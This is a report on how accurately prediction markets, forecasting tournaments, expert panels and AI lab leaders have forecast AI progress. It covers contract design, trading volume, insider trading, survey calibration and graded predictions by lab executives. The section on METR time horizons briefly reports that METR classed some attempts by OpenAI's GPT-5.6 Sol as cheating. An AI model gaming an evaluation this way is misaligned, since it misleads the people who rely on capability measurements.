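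A release contract forecasts a company's decision. Kalshi's general terms for these contracts, *MODELRELEASE*, exclude a closed beta but count a release to only some paying members. A company could therefore trigger a payout with a limited launch that most people can't use, or finish a very capable model and keep it for internal use without triggering one. The terms don't cover renaming, whereas the ranking contract still counts a model after its name changes. Traders who were right about the technology could therefore lose if the company released the system under a different version number than planned.

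These contracts attract a lot of money around major launches. In an article apparently from December 2025, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. It also reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during the following year at 11% to 15%. Manifold's play-money traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

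The real-money price is about an announcement, so converting it into a probability of AGI requires estimating how likely OpenAI would be to announce AGI if it had built it and if it hadn't. Suppose those probabilities are 80% and 5%. An 11% chance of an announcement then implies an 8% chance of AGI, because 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.11. If the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI without having built it is 10% instead, the implied chance of AGI falls to between 1% and 2%. The price is very weak evidence about AGI unless a premature announcement is very unlikely, and the favourite-longshot bias may also have inflated the price.

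### Volume and depth

An article in Asterisk judged the AI markets too poor to guide decisions, whether by a person choosing a model provider, a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation. It added that the weekly contracts cover too short a period to help with any decision.

Asterisk's figure of $25 million for AI trading looks low compared with DeFi Rate's monthly figures, which total about $202 million for Polymarket's ranking contracts alone between August 2025 and October 2026, and about $12 million for Kalshi's. More than $100 million of the Polymarket total came before March 2026, when Asterisk's data end. The two sources probably include different contracts or measure volume differently. For example, DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its $1 face value, so buying 1,000 contracts at 1 cent each adds $1,000 to volume, although the buyer paid $10.

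Polymarket's monthly ranking contracts drew $36.3 million at their peak in December 2025, but only $4.2 million in October 2026.

A market's high volume can also come largely from trades on outcomes that hardly anyone expects. Traders exchanged $31.1 million on which company would have the best model at the end of 2025, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*. The largest share, $8.7 million, was on Microsoft, but Google won. Some of the Microsoft volume may have come from traders buying "no" for a small and nearly certain return, which would add little information about which of the likely winners would win.

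Even so, the monthly ranking contracts are far easier to trade than most other AI contracts. In mid-March 2026, more than three months before settlement, Polyguana's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* showed a contract, apparently the one on DeepSeek, that traders could sell for about 2 cents and buy for about 3. The contract had $13,500 of orders near that price.

The threshold contracts attract much less trading. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists five Polymarket contracts for the end of 2026, with a combined volume of $95,000. Traders had exchanged $38 in the previous 24 hours. A weekly contract in Struct's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24* attracted 35 traders and $1,182, so a single small order could have set its price.

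Spreads vary just as widely. SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026), a promotional guide, lists a Kalshi contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro before August at 50 cents for "yes" and 56 cents for "no". Buying "no" at 56 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 44, so the spread was 6 cents. On Crypto.com, a contract on Anthropic going public before OpenAI cost 91 cents for "yes" and 22 cents for "no", a spread of 13 cents. Any probability between 78% and 91% is consistent with those prices.

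Kalshi has a contract based on test scores, which answers part of Asterisk's complaint about Arena. It pays if a company has Kalshi's "highest ranked model" for coding on LiveBench at the end of 2026. In late August, traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model led the table by two points, but there were no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median chance of 35% on the same contract, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. It also gave a 9.5% chance to a company that Kalshi hadn't listed, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. The panel's make-up is unclear, so its forecast is not a strong reason to reject the market's. But with so few bids on the contract, a 25-point disagreement justifies a wider range around 60%.

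Election markets offer some evidence that thin trading reduces accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared markets with poll-based models before the 2024 US election. Kalshi was more accurate than all of these models in the national, state and Senate races. Its markets on individual House districts did worse, which the study attributes to low volume and the resulting weak incentives. However, those markets ran for only six days, and district races may be harder to forecast.

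### A small track record

No published study appears to score AI contracts separately. Asterisk's accuracy figures and the returns for Polymarket's Tech category both mix AI with other subjects. DeFi Rate lists the winners of 15 monthly ranking contracts, but not the earlier prices needed to score them.

News reports and price-tracking sites have published a few prices from before contracts settled. The table shows four of these prices, all for contracts that have since reached their deadlines. They were found by chance, and none is from exactly 30 or 90 days before settlement.

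| Contract | Time before settlement | Price of "yes" | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek ranks first, end of June 2026 | 106 days | 3 cents | No | 0.001 |
| Google ranks first, end of October 2026 | 18 days | 70 cents | Yes | 0.090 |
| Anthropic ranks first, end of July 2026 | Unknown | 98 cents | Yes | 0.000 |
| Google releases Gemini 3.5 Pro before August 2026 | Unknown | 50 cents | Unconfirmed | 0.250 either way |

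Four forecasts are too few to establish how accurate these markets are, although their Brier score of 0.085 looks good. Two of the four were close to certain when recorded, and the release contract accounts for most of the error. The sample includes no threshold contracts because none had both an available price and a confirmed outcome.

The list of monthly winners is more useful, because it shows how hard the ranking is to predict. Google won on Polymarket every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. The previous month's winner therefore won again 12 times out of 14. A forecaster who gave it an 86% chance of doing so every month would have had a Brier score of 0.12. Choosing 86% would have taken hindsight, but traders' forecasts a month ahead would still have to score below about 0.12 to show that they know more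 than who won last time.

In October, the market did much better than this baseline. On about October 13, Anthropic's contract implied a 23% chance that the company would keep first place. The squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.73 for the baseline's 86%. This is the best evidence for the markets, but the comparison gives them an advantage because the baseline used only September's result, while traders had almost two more weeks of news and could watch Arena's leaderboard change. A fairer test would compare the price with a forecast that whichever company leads the table that day will still lead at the end of the month.

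Close to settlement, the market price gives nearly the same information as the leaderboard. On November 24, Polymarket gave Google a 97% chance of winning the month, when Google's models already held the top three places. Predicting a change of leader is harder, but the lead changed only twice in those 15 months, so even a complete price history would contain just two tests of that skill. Questions about benchmark scores, which Metaculus users and expert panels forecast, offer more tests and come closer to measuring AI ability.

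### Insider trading

Some people know the answers to these questions before market prices reflect them. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used confidential company data to risk about $2.75 million and profited by about $1.2 million. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) explains that the bets were on Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of trending searches, not on AI contracts.

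OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report summarized by Gizmodo. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). These patterns suggest insider trading, but some well-timed bets will come from luck or careful reading of public clues.

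OpenAI forbids its staff from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Google called its engineer's alleged bets "a serious breach of our policies" in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). The company also said that the tool he used was available to all employees, so a large company may have a very large number of potential insiders. The rules are hard to enforce because Polymarket accounts can be anonymous. Its trades are public, though, and an online sleuth was the first to notice the engineer's trading, according to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026). One leading platform announced in June 2026 that it would make some users verify their employer before trading in higher-risk markets, according to Sidley.

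The law on insider trading in these markets is also unsettled. In 2025, a US appeals court vacated the wire fraud conviction of a former employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on its confidential plans. The court held that business information counts as property under the wire fraud statute only if it has independent economic value to the company. A major model's release date might pass that test more easily than OpenSea's plans. Prosecutors could also charge commodities fraud, which doesn't require the information to be property, but only if prediction market contracts fall under US commodities law, which defendants may dispute.

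Insider trading is unfair to the people on the other side of the bet, but it could still make prices more accurate. According to Asterisk, the right insiders probably have decisively better information on most short-term questions. In the Google case, the complaint alleges that the engineer bet on the musician d4vd to be the year's most-searched person when Polymarket showed a chance near zero (Fortune, 2026). That bet won, so the engineer's purchases would have pushed the price in the right direction. But Sidley notes that he had allegedly bet on Kendrick Lamar first and switched when Google's internal data changed. Those earlier bets would have pushed the price the wrong way, and other traders could not have known that the information behind them was provisional.

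The argument works best for release dates, because someone at the company has chosen the date. But the benefit may come too late for most forecasters. If insiders buy only hours before a launch, as the browser bets suggest, their trades don't improve the price a month earlier. Insiders also profit most when they buy at a low price, so they have a reason to hide what they know for as long as they can.

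Lab employees have less of an advantage in forecasting a ranking. They may know that their company is about to release a strong model, but not how Arena's users will vote or what rivals are about to release. For a milestone a year or two away, such as AGI, nobody knows the outcome yet, so it can't leak. Employees may still guess better than outsiders because they see unreleased models.

Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a release has a 50% chance of happening this month, and a contract pays $1 if it does. One in ten of the traders who accept existing offers knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the release is going ahead, 55 of every 100 traders will buy, and if it isn't, 45 will. A purchase therefore raises the estimated chance to 55%, and a sale lowers it to 45%. To break even, anyone posting offers has to charge at least 55 cents and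 pay no more than 45 cents. This 10-cent spread would discourage traders with useful but modest information, such as a careful reader of public code who thinks the chance is 53%.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether insiders have driven other traders away from AI contracts. If they have, the damage would be greatest in small markets, where a few bad losses could lead most of the people willing to post offers to quit.

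## How well have experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities?

Surveys can cover benchmark scores directly, so they are a better test than leaderboard contracts of whether anyone can foresee AI progress. The record so far comes from a forecasting tournament in 2022, an online survey about 2025, and an expert panel that began in the summer of 2025. On the AI questions with known answers, tournament and panel participants mostly underestimated progress. The online survey's median forecasts of benchmark scores were much closer, but its median forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure.

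### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts in these subjects. Participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

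The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The AI results cover three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group gave to what happened.

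| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If each figure is the chance that the group gave to a result at least as strong as the real one, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many questions, because results would beat their median forecast as often as they fell short of it. If the four outcomes were independent, such forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4 times in a hundred. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly AI models improved. If they were perfectly correlated, they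 would count as one outcome, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. The real chances are somewhere between these two cases, so the superforecasters were probably too cautious about AI, while the evidence that the experts were too cautious is weaker.

The experts' more accurate AI forecasts may come from general optimism about technology rather than better knowledge of AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about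 equally accurate.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Predicting no change would have been a poor forecast for AI benchmark scores, which were rising fast.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of participants' scores, whereas the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Taking the median helped little on AI because it only cancels errors in opposite directions,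 and most participants' forecasts were too low.

### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. The research group Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

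Some benchmark scores jumped when OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey period. For those benchmarks, the table uses the higher scores as the starting figures. The last column shows the median respondent's forecast gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so a figure above 100% means the forecast was too high.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
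|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

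On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that a model starts with, and 1 matches human experts. On all six measures, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been.

The FrontierMath forecast was so accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. Before o3 came out, the median forecast was about 30% below the result, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but o3 scored about 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests, which settled the question.

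Other results were also hard to establish. OSWorld's operators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later revised the year's top score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a model that wasn't tested might have scored higher. The closest matches in the table are therefore partly due to luck.

Forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate among the benchmarks. Some respondents judged the tasks hard and did not extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these could make their models look dangerous. This second group was predicting what companies would disclose as well as what AI could do, and overestimated companies' reluctance to publish.

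Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Combined revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

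Forecasts of other real-world outcomes were mixed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of a high rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened, so these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A question about a fourth category, persuasion, couldn't be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure rose from about 0.4% to 0.625%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

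A survey like this one is therefore better evidence about next year's benchmark scores than about AI's real-world effects. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data on those effects to extrapolate from. Their forecasts were too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so no single correction would have fixed both errors.

The shorter horizon is a more likely explanation for the good benchmark forecasts than a belief in rapid progress. Respondents were looking one year ahead and could see how fast scores were rising, while the tournament's participants were looking up to three years ahead and had not yet seen ChatGPT. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than those who expected such machines later.

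A strong record over one year doesn't guarantee a good forecast for the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66. The new figure is also a forecast, so it doesn't prove the old one wrong, but it shows that a careful estimate can become outdated within weeks.

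The survey has a 2026 edition, but nobody can score it fully until the year ends.

### The expert panel

LEAP collects monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Several of its questions about AI capabilities already have answers or nearly do.

One forecast for 2030 came true almost immediately. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. However, a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 14% forecast meant solving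 about two. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast was still much too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, three days before the survey closed. That result exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

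It is less clear how far models have advanced since then. Mythos was still the newest model on METR's public list in August, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 11.3 hours if attempts METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek (2026). Those figures are probably for 50% success, so they don't settle LEAP's question about 80% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also warned that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

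*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of the longest time horizon at 80% success: 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. It converts scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities into METR's measure. If that estimate is right, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was too low by a factor of about eight, and AI has already passed eight hours, which the median expert expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

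But Naam cites the estimate as an example of how misleading such figures are. It is 133 times the 80% horizon that OpenAI found for AI on its own staff's work and 177 times the one Google found for its staff's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The companies' data may also understate what AI can do, because some of the tasks may be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no system could succeed on 80%. A panellist who expected slow progress could be wrong about METR's test and still be roughly right about everyday work.

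LEAP's question about Millennium problems resolved as true in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The panel had answered it about fourteen months earlier, between August 18 and September 15, 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert's forecast of 60% by 2040 has a squared error of 0.16. If the experts were consistent, they gave 2027 and 2030 no higher a probability than 2040, so their median for those earlier dates was at most 60%. A quarter of them gave 30% or less for 2040, so their squared errors are at least 0.49 for all three dates.

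The timing makes the forecast look worse. If the median expert had spread the 60% at a constant rate over about fifteen years, the chance of a proof in the first fourteen months would have been about 7%. Someone who expected AI to become better at mathematics would have put even less probability on those months. One proof isn't enough to show that the panel is badly calibrated, since 7% events sometimes happen, but it is evidence for forecasts of faster progress. If another forecaster had given a 21% chance for the same months, the likelihood ratio would be 3 in that forecaster's favor.

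The Institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for the whole panel. The examples above are ones the Institute highlighted or that made the news, and surprising misses are more likely to attract attention than forecasts that were about right. The examples also come from one period of rapid progress, so they aren't independent. They justify adjusting the panel's benchmark forecasts upwards and allowing for much higher outcomes, but they aren't enough to calculate a reliable multiplier.

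Superforecasters are no longer consistently more cautious than experts about AI. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society. But in the late 2025 survey wave about AI research, experts still tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed. Adjusting superforecasters' current forecasts for the caution they showed in 2022 could therefore be a mistake.

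### How the sample and the wording change the answer

Forecasts can depend more on who is asked than on how the target is defined. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The AI Digest's survey set a harder target, in which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet half of the AI Digest's respondents expected that target to be met by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for the easier one. People who follow an AI newsletter are probably more likely than most experts to expect rapid progress.

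LEAP's experts are also a broad group. The second wave had 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so more than half came from economics or policy. This mix may be useful for questions about adoption, but the group's median forecast shouldn't be read as the view of people who build AI.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. LEAP asked about that separately, and the median expert gave it an 80% chance. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2050 if it arrived before 2100. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is approximate because the medians come from separate questions. AGI would become more likely than not at a later date, somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

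Seemingly small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts enormously. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed the odds of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Extinction is an extreme case because people have little experience with very small probabilities, but AI timelines are also sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, the forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for automating all tasks. The gap surprised the group because occupations are made up of tasks.

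LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and resolve most customer complaints. Some homes would have robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The survey had no "none of these" option, and critics objected that this left people who expected less progress without a suitable choice. They also objected that calling this scenario "slow" could make rapid progress seem normal.

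One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that the panel's other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people had even thought that the slow scenario had already happened. For software, the scenario no longer looks very demanding. Cotra reports that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of 19 METR tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. But METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and they are not evidence about household robots. The missing option is also still a problem, because a panellist who answered "slow" could have expected that scenario or much less progress.

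A more serious problem was that the answers were predicted shares of the panel's vote, not probabilities. Suppose one panellist is sure that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 25%, but the first thinks "rapid" has almost no chance of winning a majority, while the second gives it a 25% chance. The average expert's answer of 23% could reflect either view, but the Institute presented it as the chance of rapid progress until it reworded its report.

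Summaries of surveys can leave out other qualifications too. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's blog post about LEAP's fifth wave omitted nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people see them, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

The author who defended the scenario question said that settling it by the panel's later opinions makes it possible to reward accuracy when there is no objective answer. But this gives panellists a reason to predict what their colleagues will think instead of what AI will do. LEAP's AGI question similarly depends on whether most panellists agree that AGI exists. A question in the 2022 tournament depended on whether one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters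 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A low probability could reflect doubts about AGI or doubts that Bostrom would affirm it.

People may not put much effort into their answers without a reward for accuracy. The AI Digest's survey had a public leaderboard, but some respondents still forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score possible. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose round numbers such as 1% or 2% for public concern without much thought. Rewards also work poorly for forecasts about distant dates, because nobody can know for years who was right.

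Survey answers can go out of date within weeks. The AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents had based their SWE-bench forecasts on a record of 55% when o3 had already scored 71.7%. Traders can react to a new model within minutes, but a published median doesn't change until the next survey. When using a survey median, it helps to check when respondents answered and which models have come out since.

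## How have lab leaders' capability predictions turned out?

Lab leaders see new models before traders and survey panels do, so their forecasts could be unusually well informed. Several leaders have made predictions whose deadlines have passed. Most of the clear predictions were right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon, and at least one was too cautious.

### Rules for grading

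Anyone grading a prediction should start from the exact words of the original interview or post, because later retellings often change them. The grader also needs the date of the prediction, its deadline and a threshold for success.

Judging a leader's statement also requires knowing whether it was a forecast, a goal or a possibility. A forecast such as "We'll be there in six months" can turn out to be wrong. A missed goal isn't necessarily a wrong forecast, because the leader may never have thought success was likely. A possibility such as "We may be there" is compatible with any outcome, though a leader who keeps raising possibilities that don't happen still misleads people.

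A prediction's result at its deadline and its result today need to be recorded separately. A six-month forecast that comes true after 18 months was wrong, but it would still have been useful to someone planning two years ahead.

The table applies these rules to ten statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman and his company OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The last column gives each statement's status in early December 2026.

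| Statement | Kind | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Grade now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Forecast | September 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic, less elsewhere | Wrong date; true at Anthropic by September 2026 |
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Possibility | End of 2025 | Agents in use, effect on most firms unclear | Too vague |
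| OpenAI, autumn 2025: an automated research intern | Goal | September 2026 | OpenAI reported success | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | Goal | March 2028 | | Not due |
| Musk: full self-driving with no hands on the wheel | Forecast | 2020 | Not met | Wrong date, by more than four years |
| Musk, 2024: AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Forecast | End of 2025 | Not met | Wrong date |
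| Musk, 2025: superintelligence that year or "next year for sure" | Forecast | End of 2026 | | Not met, with under four weeks left |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI writes most code for Meta's coding agents in 12 to 18 months | Forecast | October 2026 | No public figure for that code | Can't be graded yet |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026, "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond | Forecast | 2026 and 2028 | | Too cautious |
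| Hassabis, January 2026: 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade | Probability | About 2030 | | Not due |

### Amodei and 90% of code

Amodei made his prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was less definite about the twelve-month outlook, saying "we may be in a world where" AI writes essentially all of the code by then. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

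He didn't say whose code he meant, and how accurate the prediction was depends on that. He was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant code written across the whole profession, but he later defended the prediction by pointing to Anthropic and some of the companies it works with.

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Amodei said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated the company-wide share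 at about 50% of merged code, meaning code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%, although the company's total might have been close to 90% if it included single-use scripts.

Amodei's prediction came true for Anthropic's own code in 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May. In September it wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. Companies can be sued over false statements in such filings, so the figure deserves more trust than a remark in an interview. If the two counts are comparable, Anthropic probably crossed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, or 8 to 12 months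 after the latest date he had predicted. Redwood Research, a critic of the prediction, had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, so its estimate was at best about right and may have been a little early.

The Decoder's headline put Anthropic's May figure at over 90%, but the article put it at more than 80%. Anyone relying on headlines to date when the figure passed 90% could have been months too early.

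Amodei's forecast looks better when compared with a forecast of no change, which in March 2025 would have put the share at perhaps 3%. If the true share in the autumn was about 50%, the no-change forecast was off by 47 points and Amodei's by 40.

For the software industry as a whole, the forecast was much further off. The Information asked Claude to grade it after the deadline, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that made it into production. These are a chatbot's estimates from surveys, but no plausible error would account for the gap between 25% and 90%. Some parts of the industry were closer. The head of one AI start-up told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps. The start-up investor Y Combinator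 said that about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group used AI to write at least 95% of their code, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

There seems to be no industry-wide figure for late 2026, so it's unclear whether this version has since come true. The same article reports a slower forecast, not yet due, from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who expected AI to generate 95% of all code within five years.

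Amodei said that AI would eventually take over the remaining human tasks, but he gave no date. People often read his words as a stronger claim, that AI would write code without needing programmers. That hasn't happened even at Anthropic, where engineers still direct and review Claude's work. In September 2026, when Claude's share of the code passed 90%, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

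The prediction that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 came true for some individuals, but not for Anthropic on average. In January, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Two months after the deadline, the company's figure was still "more than 80%".

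AI's share of code is also a poor guide to how much work it replaces. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer had typed as much as before and Claude had supplied all the extra code, Claude's share would have been 87.5%. AI's share could therefore be near 90% without people writing any less code, although people at Anthropic do type much less.

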